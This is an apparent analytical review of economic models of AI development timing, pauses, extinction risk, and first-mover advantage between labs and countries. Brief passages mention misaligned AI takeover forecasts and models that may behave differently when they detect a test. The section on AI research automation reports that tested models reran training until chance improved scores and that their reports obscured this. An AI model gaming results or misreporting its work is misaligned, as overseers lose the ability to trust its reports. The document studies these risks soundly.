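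How soon that happens depends on risk aversion, γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, and society should run the AI for 40 years, accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction for a 55-fold rise in consumption. When γ is 2, well-being approaches an upper limit as consumption grows, and society should stop after 4.5 years, with 57 percent more consumption and a 4 percent chance of extinction. If the annual risk is 2 percent instead of 1, society shouldn't run the AI at all, whether γ is 1 or 2. Jones made up both annual risks to illustrate the trade-off.

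In a second model, society takes a single risk of extinction in exchange for permanently faster growth. The table gives the highest risk worth taking when growth would otherwise be 2 percent a year.

| What AI brings | γ just above 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of 10 percent a year | 35 percent | 4.9 percent | 1.9 percent |
| Infinite consumption at once | 93 percent | 7.1 percent | 2.6 percent |
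| Growth of 10 percent and half the death rate | 57 percent | 29 percent | 26.5 percent |

In Jones's model, even infinite wealth doesn't justify a 10 percent risk of extinction if risk aversion (γ) is 2 or more. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) also finds that a planner with risk aversion above 1 tolerates very little extinction risk, however much AI speeds up growth. Halving the death rate, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years in Jones's model, would justify a much larger risk. The economic case for accepting a large risk therefore depends mostly on medical advances.

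These limits compare using AI with never using it. A society willing to accept a 29 percent risk might still do better by waiting a year if that would cut the risk from 20 to 15 percent. Jones acknowledges that delay may be best while safety work is lowering the risk. Houlden (2024) added pauses to the model in an Effective Altruism Forum post, and with a 2025 correction to the code, pausing is optimal in some cases.

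### Learning about harms before depending on AI

Waiting can also show how dangerous a technology is. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study how quickly industries should adopt a technology that grows faster than the old one but may cause a disaster. In their example, a disaster has a 20 percent chance of ever happening, and if one is coming, it takes 20 years to arrive on average. The damage would be one to five times the output of each industry using the technology, and half of those industries couldn't switch back to the old one. Each year without a disaster is evidence of safety, and after 20 such years, the chance that one is still to come has fallen to about 8 percent.

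If output grows by 2 percent a year with the old technology and 2.6 percent with the new one, the first industry switches after about 18 years under their formula and the last after about 40. If growth with the new technology is 3.8 percent, the first switch comes after about 9 years, but the last takes almost 60. Full adoption takes longer because a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong. Faster growth also puts more of the benefit in the distant future, so a few years' delay sacrifices a smaller part of it. If the damage is smaller than the technology's output, faster growth instead favours faster adoption.

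Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns at the same rate no matter how few industries use the technology. They argue that people can recognize many kinds of misuse before a technology is used everywhere. If some harms appear only with wide use, holding back will also keep us from seeing them. In *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, published in Economic Policy, the economist Joshua Gans similarly argues that unless we are very worried about the harms, a pause makes sense only if we can learn about them during it. This favours limiting deployment while research and small trials continue.

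### Counting the people now alive

About 170,000 people die every day, many of them from diseases that a superintelligence might cure. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, therefore compares launching it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. He assumes that people now alive have 40 years left on average, and that a successful launch would extend this to 1,400 by keeping everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. An immediate launch then lengthens life expectancy if the chance that it kills everyone is below 1 − 40/1,400, or 97 percent. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 percent.

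The 97 percent figure, too, assumes that the only alternative is never to launch. When waiting makes AI safer, the best choice is often to wait. In Bostrom's model, people die at a constant rate of 2.5 percent a year, which acts much like the discount rate in the break-even calculation. When the risk starts at 20 percent, waiting a year is worthwhile if the risk falls to about 18 percent. The table gives some of the optimal waiting times from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

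| Yearly fall in the risk | 20 percent starting risk | 50 percent starting risk | 20 percent, with 3 percent discounting | 50 percent, with 3 percent discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | none | none | none | 29 years |
| 10 percent | 8 months | 9.4 years | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| 50 percent | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90 percent | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

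Discounting lengthens the wait in Bostrom's model, although it made delay harder to justify in the break-even calculation, because most of the model's benefit comes centuries from now. At 3 percent a year, 1,400 years of expected life are worth only about 33 years today, while 40 years are worth 18, so people have much less to gain from gambling on AGI. If life after AGI would also be twice as good, people have more to gain soon, and the wait for a 20 percent risk falling by 10 percent a year drops from 2.6 years to zero.

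The model probably exaggerates the cost of a short delay. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is about 0.8 percent of a world population of just over 8 billion. The model's constant death rate of 2.5 percent a year gives the right average lifespan but counts many later deaths too early. With the actual death rate and a starting risk of 20 percent, waiting a year would be worthwhile if the risk fell to about 19.5 percent in that time.

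Bostrom also leaves out future generations, who would lose everything in an extinction. In a reply to critics of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he declined to defend this as the correct moral view and called it one possible component of a more plausible one. Among people now alive, the old and the ill gain more from an early launch, while the young have more time to wait for a safer one.

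Under many assumptions, Bostrom prefers to reach AGI quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment. He expects researchers to learn fastest once they can test the actual system and use it to help with safety work. This resembles Aschenbrenner's plan to save the delay for the end, and the same objection applies.

### When waiting is dangerous

A delay also prolongs dangers that already exist. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) distinguishes state risk, which comes from having a technology, from transition risk, which comes from developing a new one. A nuclear arsenal creates state risk for as long as it exists, while an experiment that could go disastrously wrong creates transition risk once.

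If the present level of technology carries a 1 percent annual risk of destroying civilization, the total risk is 18 percent if it takes 20 years to reach a safer level, and less than 10 percent if it takes 10. If technology never advances, the risk is 63 percent after a century and approaches certainty over time. When all risk is state risk, meaning it comes from time spent at a given level of technology, faster progress can't increase the total. The world reaches safer technology sooner if it lies ahead, and if it doesn't, catastrophe is certain anyway. Trammell and Aschenbrenner add that richer societies are willing to spend more on safety, so risk may rise and then fall as wealth grows.

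Speed affects transition risk differently. If each experiment has a fixed chance of causing a catastrophe, going faster changes when a catastrophe might happen but not how likely it is, and a permanent halt avoids the danger. If experiments are more dangerous when many happen at once, faster growth increases the total risk, according to a passage from the paper quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026). A newer version of the paper, by Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), concludes that total risk is typically lowest at a growth rate above zero, and possibly a high one.

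This argument is stronger against general stagnation than against slowing AI alone. The result for state risk holds only if every technology that affects safety speeds up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which protective tools improve on a fixed schedule and accelerating everything else makes catastrophe certain. Proposals to pace AI resemble the reverse case, because they slow capabilities while safety research continues.

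Some state risk still remains during a pause, because existing models stay in use and the world has to wait for any help that advanced AI could give against pandemics or war. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, concludes that delay tends to reduce the total risk when the risk from AI is high relative to other risks. If other threats have a 0.1 percent chance of destroying civilization each year and safe AI would end them, a year's delay has to lower a 20 percent AI risk by only 0.08 percentage points to improve the odds of survival. Someone who cares only about survival should therefore accept delays that someone who discounts AI's benefits at 3 percent a year would refuse.

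### Computing power that accumulates during a pause

Chip factories could keep running during a pause in AI research. Bostrom warns that if hardware and algorithms keep improving, developers could use the accumulated advances all at once when the pause ends. AI would then improve more abruptly, and people would have had less time to get used to weaker systems. In an extreme case, dangerous models could run on home computers, where no government could control them.

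*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), the companion paper to Gan's study of racing labs, can be used to quantify this objection. It again assumes that computing power doubles every six months, and also that quadrupling computing power doubles the speed of research. After a 12-month pause, a lab could therefore do research twice as fast. If it again spent half its compute on capabilities, the takeoff period would last about 11 months instead of 18. The pause would delay the end of takeoff by only about five months and shorten the most dangerous stage.

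But the lab doesn't have to return to full speed. With four times as much compute, it can repeat the original 18-month path using 12.5 percent of its compute for capability research instead of 50 percent, and use the difference for safety. The chips accumulated during a pause are therefore most dangerous if the pause expires with no further limit on research, and can make development safer if a limit continues.

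Gan's model assumes that training a stronger AI system adds the same danger however quickly it happens, so it can't show how harmful an abrupt restart would be. It also leaves out improvements in algorithms during the pause, which would let a lab advance faster with the same share of its chips. A limit based on compute alone might therefore be too loose.

### How far estimates of the risk differ

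Estimates of the risk range from 5 to 75 percent. Researcher surveys published in 2025 found medians of 5 to 10 percent. In 2026, Roussel and colleagues used 15 percent, and the AI Futures Project estimated 75 percent. Gan also cites a 2022 forecast by the group Samotsvety, which gave misaligned AI a 25 percent chance of taking over by 2100.

The estimates differ partly because the 75 percent figure applies only to a full-speed race through the takeoff period, while the surveys cover future AI more generally. Someone who thought such a race had a 10 percent chance of happening, and that AI was otherwise harmless, could accept the 75 percent figure and still put the overall risk at 7.5 percent. The rest of the gap is real disagreement, and there is no record of past AI catastrophes to show which forecasters are well calibrated. A survey median can also hide a wide spread of answers, as in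 one of the surveys behind the 15 percent figure.

Disagreement about the size of the risk changes how much a delay has to achieve. At a 3 percent discount rate, a one-year delay is worthwhile if it removes 1 percent of a 75 percent risk, 9 percent of a 25 percent risk, 27 percent of a 10 percent risk, or 57 percent of a 5 percent risk. People with the highest risk estimates can therefore support a delay that reduces the risk only slightly, while those with the lowest need good evidence that safety research works.

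### Whether extra time becomes safety

In Gan's scenario, a year's pause at the start of the takeoff period cuts the cumulative hazard by about 63 percent. That would lower a 5 percent risk to 1.9 percent, just enough to justify the pause. If safety research were half as productive, the risk would fall only to 3.1 percent, which would not be enough. Even at that lower productivity, the pause would be justified if the starting risk were 10 percent, because the risk would fall to about 6.3 percent and it only needs to fall to 7.3 percent.

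The 63 percent figure is based on the AI Futures Project's judgment, and Gan points out that nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes. Amodei's argument that current models make the research far more productive is plausible, but it doesn't include a number either. Bostrom assumes the rates of progress in each stage.

Developers could collect better evidence by holding a model's capabilities fixed, spending several more months on safety, and comparing its failures before and after on tests that nobody had used during the work. Anthropic's six-week delay could provide such a comparison if the company published both sets of results. Fewer failures wouldn't prove that the risk of catastrophe had fallen by the same proportion, especially if the model behaved differently when it detected a test. But a delay that produced no measurable improvement would be a strong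 reason to doubt the case for a longer one.

Without such evidence, a regulator may be unable to promise both low risk and a short delay. Gan considers a regulator that caps the hazard from each of three companies at about 1.6 percent a month and limits the delay to one year. Without any safety research, the final model's hazard would be 57 times the cap, so researchers would have to halve it almost six times. With all compute devoted to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months in the scenario, or about 17 months in total. The companies have 30 months, the original 18 plus the one-year delay. If safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as Gan assumes, the regulator cannot keep both promises under any rule.

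One policy keeps them as long as safety research is at least 69 percent as productive as Gan assumes. The labs spend a year entirely on safety, then repeat the original development path and put all their spare compute into more safety research. At that minimum productivity, the risk of catastrophe is 8 percent, but customers receive no AI services for 30 months and lose 13 percent of the services' value over five years. Few companies could survive that long without sales. If better evidence showed regulators that research was fully as productive as Gan assumes, they could shorten the initial pause to 7.5 months and reduce customers' loss to 4.1 percent.

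## How much a company gains by being first

A company that slows down alone becomes less likely to be first, so how much it loses depends on how much being first is worth. Gan's figure for that value isn't based on customer data, but economists have studied first-mover advantage in other industries for decades, and records of AI usage now give some idea of how long a lead lasts.

### Where the advantage comes from

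The best-known account is Montgomery and Lieberman's *First Movers Advantages* (1988). *First Movers Advantages* named three ways to benefit from being first, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *How First-Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip on Entrepreneurs*. A pioneer can keep a technical lead, get scarce resources before its rivals, or win customers who stay loyal.

All three have counterparts in AI. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) describes two feedback loops. Users' prompts and corrections help a company improve its model, and the better model attracts more users. A company with the best internal model can also use it to write code and build the next model sooner. The scarce resources include chips and data centres. The OECD policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets* reports that three companies had 74 percent of the cloud market in 2023,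 and Nvidia had 90 percent of the market for graphics processors. Customers may stay loyal because an AI agent that has learned its user's habits is harder to replace than a chatbot that answers isolated questions, and because developers may tune their software to one company's model.

Montgomery and Lieberman also list four advantages of arriving late. Later entrants can copy what the pioneer paid to discover. In AI, for example, a competitor can train a smaller model to imitate the outputs of a larger one, which is called distillation. Later entrants can also wait until they know which technology works and what customers want. A change in technology can give them a new way into the market, and the pioneer may be slow to adapt to it. Choi and colleagues add that user data may give little advantage if rivals can get similar data, or if more data soon stop improving the model.

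### What happened to pioneers in other industries

Early studies found that pioneers had an average market share of about 30 percent. But the main databases included only companies that had survived, and relied on those companies to say whether they were pioneers. In one database, 52 percent said they were.

Golder and Tellis (1993), in *Pioneer Advantage*, used books and press reports from the time to find the first company to sell in each of 36 product categories. They also identified each category's early leader, the company with the largest share when the market began to grow.

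| | First company to sell | Early leader |
|---|---|---|
| Failed | 47 percent | 8 percent |
| Average market share | 10 percent | 28 percent |
| Still the market leader | 11 percent | more than half |

The early leaders entered an average of 13 years after the pioneers. 3M was selling copying machines in 1950, nine years before Xerox, and MITS sold personal computers six years before IBM. In the 16 categories that began after the Second World War, the median pioneer led for five years.

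Golder and Tellis examined about 500 brands in 50 categories, or about ten per category. A brand picked at random would lead its category about 10 percent of the time, so the 11 percent of pioneers that lead theirs do hardly better than chance. A large share early in a market's growth is a much better sign of lasting success than being first to sell. But the early share may not cause the success, because a well-run company is likely to have both.

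Pioneers do worse where technology keeps improving. In durable goods, such as video recorders, 67 percent of pioneers failed, compared with 28 percent in nondurable goods, such as soft drinks. *Deconstructing the Pioneer's Advantage*, which also covers 36 product categories, finds that pioneers have smaller market shares and fail more often when later entrants can use better technology. They also do worse where customers care more about quality than variety. In a 2016 study of European mobile-phone companies, described in UCLA Anderson Review, pioneers lost their advantages in market share and profit when third-generation networks arrived. AI companies release better models several times a year, so their market looks like one where pioneers struggle.

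### How long an AI company stays ahead

Some of the most detailed public data on AI model use come from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can reach hundreds of models through one connection. It counts usage in tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) found that the most popular model usually keeps its position for only a few months. The ten most popular models of December 2025 handled about 60 percent of all tokens, but none of them existed in February.

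Companies lost the lead quickly too. Anthropic had about half of the usage at its peak in early 2025, and Google had just over 40 percent by the middle of the year. xAI took a large share from both after it released a coding model in August.

Technical leads have also become shorter. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each had the highest benchmark scores for about a year, but the top-scoring model has changed much more often since April 2024. According to the OECD, the number of developers offering the best performance available at some price rose from two to eight in the three years to April 2026, and a developer typically stays in that group for only a few months.

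Companies hold on to customers better than individual models do. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025), an earlier study of OpenRouter, found that when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, usage of Anthropic's previous model fell, while usage of rival models barely changed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also stayed ahead of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in usage, although it cost more than twice as much and scored 60 percent on a coding benchmark, compared with Gemini's 73 percent. This may be partly because Google limited how much developers could use the first version of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

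Demirer and colleagues studied individual firms using Microsoft's cloud service and found that the share using more than one model in a month rose from about 25 to 50 percent between mid-2023 and mid-2025. Most of those firms still sent over 90 percent of their usage to a single model, so they seem to have been trying out alternatives rather than dividing their work. Fradkin found that popular apps use several models, which suggests that customers are easier to win over, but an app's total combines many users, each of whom may be loyal to one model.

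OpenRouter's data probably overstate how quickly a typical customer would leave. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) puts OpenRouter's share of the market for running language models at just under 1 percent. Its users are mostly programmers and young companies, and they have chosen a service that makes switching easy. The data also leave out ChatGPT and other consumer apps, where habit may matter more.

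### What imitators do to a lead

A lead is worth less if others can soon sell the same thing cheaply. Demirer and colleagues found that the lowest price of a model as capable as GPT-4 fell about a thousandfold in two years. At a steady rate, that is 82 percent every six months, so a company that reached GPT-4's level six months late would have had to compete with prices less than a fifth of what they had been. The OECD's quality-adjusted price index, which covers language models in general and not just the cheapest at a fixed level of quality, fell nearly 80 percent between January 2024 and April 2026.

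Much of this pressure comes from open models, which any company with enough chips can run and sell. a16z says the Chinese ones are only months behind the American leaders. Open models cost about 90 percent less than closed models with similar benchmark scores, but they handled only about 25 percent of OpenRouter's tokens in December 2025, down from a higher share in August. If each of those tokens cost a tenth as much as a closed model's, open models would bring in only about 3 percent of the revenue. Buyers may be paying for reputation, privacy, customer support or abilities that benchmarks miss. Imitation has sharply cut the price of older capabilities, but it has had a much smaller effect on the leading companies' revenue.

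Even a short lead can give a company a strong reason to hurry, because the company can charge the highest prices only in the first few months. Suppose a company's new model will be the best available for four months, until a rival releases a better one. If the company alone delays its release by a month, it loses a quarter of that time. If a common rule delays both companies by a month, the company still gets its four months, starting a month later.

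### Rushing to release or letting a rival go first

Choi and colleagues model two companies that have each developed an AI product that may be unsafe. Each can release its product now, or test it for a period and then decide whether to release it. Releasing a product reveals whether it is safe, and a company withdraws an unsafe one. If only one company releases now and its product is safe, it keeps more than half of the market after its rival enters. An accident harms the company that caused it but doesn't ruin its rival, so accidents in this model are much less serious than the catastrophes in the earlier models.

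Suppose a company that has the market to itself earns 100 per period from a safe product, and an accident costs it 450. Each product has a 20 percent chance of being unsafe, so releasing one untested has an expected value of 80 − 90 = −10 in the first period. Testing finds every fault. Because the companies use similar technology, the chance that both products are safe is 72 percent. If both release now, they split the market, and each bears half the accident cost if its own product is unsafe. The table shows one company's expected payoff over two equally important periods.

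| Position of the company | First mover keeps 55 percent | 60 percent | 70 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both wait | 44 | 44 | 44 |
| It releases alone | 38 | 41 | 48 |
| It waits while the rival releases | 40 | 37 | 30 |
| Both release | 39 | 39 | 39 |

If the first mover keeps 70 percent of the market, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and both companies release untested products. At 60 percent, it is a stag hunt, in which a company rushes only if it expects its rival to. Choi and colleagues call this the fear of missing out. At 55 percent, waiting is best whatever the rival does. Companies gain more from rushing when their technologies are similar, because a company with a safe product is then more likely to face a rival that also has one.

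When tests are less reliable, a company can learn more by watching its rival. Suppose the products are either both safe or both unsafe, testing detects an unsafe product 70 percent of the time, an accident costs 650, and the first mover keeps 55 percent of the market. A company that releases alone expects to lose 6, while its rival, which waits to see what happens, expects to gain 36. If both wait, each expects to gain 7. Neither wants to go first, although a single release would raise their combined payoff from 14 to 30.

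This kind of waiting costs the companies money but can be good for the public, because the public suffers harm that the companies don't pay for. Choi and colleagues show that higher liability for accidents can align the companies' joint interests with society's. But each company would still have its own reason to go first, so the researchers think direct regulation may also be necessary.

A company benefits from going second only if it survives the first company's mistake. If an accident would destroy both companies, as in the models of catastrophe, a company gains nothing by letting a rival take the risk. Companies may therefore be patient with products whose faults they can correct, but still rush towards AGI.

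*Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) shows how a small advantage to being first can make companies rush to release. In its model, two companies' products improve more and more slowly during development, and the first to release gets the larger share of the market. Suppose a product reaches 63 percent of its potential quality after a year, and the companies discount profits at 10 percent a year. A company without a rival would develop its product for 29 months. If the first to release gets 51 percent of the market, both companies release after 20 months, and if it gets 60 percent, they release after about 9 months. The effect is large because the last months of development add less to profits than even a slightly larger market share does.

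Qi assumes that the first release gets the larger share even if the second is much better. Fradkin found that better models gained users quickly on OpenRouter, with most of the initial increase happening within weeks. A company that rushed out a poor AI model would probably not keep its advantage for long, so it would have less reason to hurry than it does in Qi's model.

### What a six-month head start is worth

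In Gan's contest, a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds of beating a rival by 2.5, so a six-month head start multiplies them by about 1.6. The table shows the chance of winning for a lab that is ahead of two rivals that are level with each other. With no head start, its chance would be 33 percent.

| Head start | Odds against each rival | Chance of winning the prize | Chance if arriving first matters half as much |
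|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.25 to 1 | 38 percent | 36 percent |
| 6 months | 1.6 to 1 | 44 percent | 38 percent |
| 12 months | 2.5 to 1 | 55 percent | 44 percent |

Market evidence suggests a smaller advantage than this. In the product categories Golder and Tellis studied, pioneers typically had years to establish themselves and still did little better than chance. At Gan's rate, a 13-year head start would multiply a pioneer's odds by more than 100,000. Razors and soft drinks are a poor guide to AI, but AI's own history also suggests a smaller advantage. OpenAI had the highest-scoring model for most of the period before April 2024, yet Google and Anthropic together handled more than half of OpenRouter's tokens until September 2025.

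We can't derive a replacement for 2.5 from this evidence. Even in Gan's contest, a lab that is a year ahead of two rivals loses 45 percent of the time, so OpenAI's experience would not be surprising. OpenRouter also leaves out the consumer apps where OpenAI's early start may have helped it most. Market share is only a rough substitute for the prize, which is a lasting position after AI has surpassed human scientists. The data support a lower figure for models sold to developers, but they are much weaker evidence about AI companies as a whole.

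The race could be just as fast with a lower figure, because the pressure to race in Gan's model also grows in proportion to the prize's share of the industry's total value. Gan sets that share at one half. If the prize were nearly all of that value, a year's head start would need to multiply the odds by only about 1.6 to produce the same race.

### Why AGI could be different

Rivals now catch up with the leader quickly, and customers can easily change suppliers. If the breakout argument is right, rivals will stop catching up once AI does most of the leader's research, and customers will have no comparable supplier to switch to.

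The company might also keep its best model to itself. OpenRouter records only models that companies release, and rivals can't distil a model they can't access. A company could use AGI to do its own research or enter other industries, so it wouldn't need loyal customers to profit from being first. The OECD warns that companies may already be able to shut out competitors by choosing who gets access to their most capable models.

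Rising costs could also make a lead last longer. The computing power used to train the largest models has grown about tenfold a year for a decade, according to Choi and colleagues, so a market of a given size can support fewer and fewer developers. An early winner could spend its profits on chips that others can't afford. But the largest technology companies can pay for a late start with income from their other businesses. The OECD reports that the five largest in the United States spent $400 billion on capital investment in 2025 and expected to spend $660 billion in 2026. In the interview with UCLA Anderson Review, Lieberman recommends that giant companies follow a pioneer quickly instead of going first.

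The second company to reach AGI could also find plenty of customers, because many buyers don't need the best model. In December 2025, the best model scored above 0.7 on the 0-to-1 benchmark scale that Demirer and colleagues use, but about 90 percent of OpenRouter's tokens went to models that scored about 0.6 or less. A company that arrived six months late with a slightly weaker AGI could sell to much of this market, unless the first company had used those six months to shut it out.

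AI was already helping companies build AI during the period these data cover. Google said in 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of its new code. Even so, the number of developers at the OECD's frontier grew to eight, so this feedback loop had not yet given one company a lasting lead. But the count includes cheap models as well as the most capable ones, and a gap could still be widening among models that companies use only internally.

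## How much a country gains by being first

A lead in AI could bring a country military and political power as well as profits. People who expect a small lead to become decisive think AI will speed up AI research, so the leading country will pull further ahead. Before its rivals could catch up, the leader would turn its better AI into weapons or economic control that they couldn't resist.

The lead is decisive only if every step happens. In the earlier stag hunt, with A = 100, x = 0.3 and a shared cost of 20, second place was worth 40 in an ordinary race and −100 if the winner could dominate the loser. If P is the probability that the winner can dominate, the expected gap between first and second is 60 + 140P. Racing against a restrained rival is worthwhile only if 0.2 × (60 + 140P) exceeds 20, so P has to be above 29 percent. If the three steps were equally likely, each would need a probability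 of about 66 percent, given that the earlier ones had happened.

### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

Evidence on the first step improved a great deal in 2026. METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). The estimate covers well-specified tasks, which a computer can grade. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the benchmark figure at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

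The result depends on the method. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give results from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributes about 80 percent of it to AI. If the pace has doubled, AI would account for about 80 percentage points of the 100 percent increase, and everything else for about 20. Outsiders can't check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence used in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

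Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) estimates that its model Claude led about 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. Leading a task means doing most of it from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude did none of the work fully autonomously. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its records and sorted them into categories. Claude then investigated how staff carried them out, and a separate Claude model rated the degree of automation. The estimate therefore relies on Anthropic's own model to assess its own contribution, and a share of tasks isn't necessarily the same as a share of progress.

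Even if the 26 percent figure is accurate, cutting the time for that share of the work to zero would make research only 1.35 times as fast if the rest took as long as before. Most of the speed-up that METR attributes to AI would therefore have to come from tasks that people still lead with Claude's help.

AI does much worse when it has to do research alone. In an experiment described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), the research group Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of processor time to invent a better way of training a language model. It compared their results with a recently published human method that neither model had seen. Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain after an adjustment for slower training, apparently by copying older techniques. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both repeated nearly identical training runs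 until chance produced a better score, and their reports obscured this. Two newer models that apparently knew the human method still fell short of its gain.

*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reaches a similar conclusion from two case studies. In each, agents had to answer the central question of an unpublished paper. They did all the engineering without help, but the papers' human authors rejected both results.

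These findings are compatible with METR's. A company can double its pace if people choose the ideas and check the results while AI does much of the work in between. But Aschenbrenner's scenario, in which a six-month lead is worth years, requires AI that makes research about ten times as fast. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that a naive extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, and Anthropic's researchers told METR about early signs that AI could soon contribute on its own to the most important parts of training. There is fairly good evidence for a twofold speed-up, but a tenfold speed-up is still a forecast.

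### What faster research does to a lead

Suppose a country is six months ahead of its rival when AI doubles the leader's pace but not the rival's. Over the next year, the leader makes as much progress as the rival would in two, so its lead grows from 6 to 18 months of the rival's work. If AI made the leader only 1.4 times as fast, the lead would grow to about 11 months.

But if the rival's research also doubles in speed, the rival can cover the original six-month gap in three months. Acceleration therefore lengthens a lead only if the leader keeps most of the speedup to itself. Anthropic sells its models, and a foreign developer that can use them or build good ones of its own gets some of the same help. The leader's advantage comes from the models it hasn't released and from the computing power to run them in large numbers.

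A lead can also become more important even if its length in months stays the same. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) takes the takeoff model from the study of racing labs and extends it to two countries. In the model, research with the same computing power is ten times as fast at the end of the 18-month takeoff period as at the beginning, and the second half of the progress takes only about three months. A follower that repeats the leader's path exactly six months later is behind by 6 percent of the total distance at the start of the takeoff period, but still has 71 percent to go when the leader finishes.

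Under the assumed tenfold acceleration, a constant six-month lag could become roughly twelve times as large in capability. The follower would still finish six months after the leader. Whether the lead is decisive depends on what the leader can do in those six months.

### How far ahead the United States is

The gap between American and Chinese models has shrunk. ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cites Bloomberg Intelligence estimates that Chinese models trailed by 6 percent in June 2026, down from 9 percent in May and an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous twelve months. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reports a gap of about 3 percent by October, although the Chinese state owns the newspaper.

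We can't tell how many months ahead a country is from the gap in test scores alone. If the best scores rise by 1 percent a month, a 6 percent gap is a six-month lead, but if they rise by 3 percent a month, it is a two-month lead. Scores also bunch together as models approach the maximum on a test. These comparisons include only models that outsiders can test, so a country whose companies hold back their best systems could be further ahead than the scores suggest. Gan uses a lead of six months, taken from the AI Futures Project's proposed range of four to eight months.

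The gap in computing power is much wider. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) found that the United States had about 75 percent of the computing power in its dataset and China had 15 percent. The dataset covered only 10 to 20 percent of the world's total and predates most of the current building boom. Official trade figures also miss some of China's supply. *The Epoch Brief* (Stewart, 2026) reports data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia. It also notes that China is more exposed than the United States to disruptions in the chip supply chain.

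Chinese developers have stayed close to the leaders in capability with far fewer chips. They may use chips more efficiently or learn a lot from the leaders. The explanation matters because a follower that relies on the leader's discoveries has less to learn from once the leader stops making them.

### How a follower catches up

In Gan's model the follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, the spread of knowledge from the leader. If its own research moves at speed a, the capability gap is G, and diffusion closes a share δ of the gap each month, the follower's speed is

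a + δG.

When the leader halts, the gap starts to close, but diffusion weakens as it does. If the gap was G₀ at the halt, the follower needs

(1/δ) × ln(1 + δG₀/a)

months to catch up.

For example, suppose the gap is 6 units and the follower moves at 1 unit a month, with 0.2 from its own research and 0.8 from diffusion. It is then six months behind. Once the leader stops, the follower slows as the gap closes, to 0.6 units a month with 3 units to go and little more than 0.2 near the end. It catches up after about twelve months. A follower that moved at a constant 1 unit a month through its own research alone would take six.

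If most of the follower's progress comes from diffusion, a leader acting alone can postpone dangerous AI by more than the length of its lead, which we earlier gave as the limit. Here the limit is about twice the lead.

Gan took both the six-month lag and the twelve-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project's judgment, then worked backwards to find how much diffusion would reconcile them. The answer was 81 percent of the follower's initial progress, but nobody has measured the real share. If the lag were eight months and the catch-up time still twelve, a simpler version of the model would put diffusion at only 58 percent.

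The figures on computing power suggest that twelve months may be too long an estimate of the time a follower needs to catch a halted leader. Gan's follower does as much research of its own as it could with 1.7 percent of the leader's compute. In this model, research speed rises with the square root of compute, so a country with a fifth of the leader's compute, used equally well, would do research at about 45 percent of the leader's speed. Gan calculates a similar case, in which a follower whose own research runs at 42 percent of the leader's speed, and whose lag is still six months, catches a halted leader in 7.6 months. National totals are only a rough guide, since much of a country's compute serves customers, but a follower with this much compute could catch a paused leader in less than two-thirds of the twelve months.

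A leader can lengthen the follower's catch-up time by protecting its discoveries or by restricting the follower's chips. In the main calibration, halving diffusion raises the catch-up time from 12 to 14.9 months, and cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter raises it to 13.5. In the simpler version, a 10 percent cut in either adds about 0.6 months.

### What happens when one country slows down alone

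Gan also calculates the global risk of catastrophe when the leader chooses a slower course and the follower keeps racing, starting from the same illustrative 75 percent risk for a single country at full speed. The middle column of the table shows the risk if the first country to finish the takeoff period ends the danger from both, perhaps by using its AI to stop the other programme. The last column shows the risk if the slower country continues to the end.

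| What the leader does | Global risk if the first to finish ends the danger | Global risk if both continue to the end |
|---|---|---|
| Races | 80 percent | 99 percent |
| Pauses for 12 months and does safety research | 29 percent | 94 percent |
| Pauses for 12 months and gives all its compute to customers | 71 percent | 96 percent |
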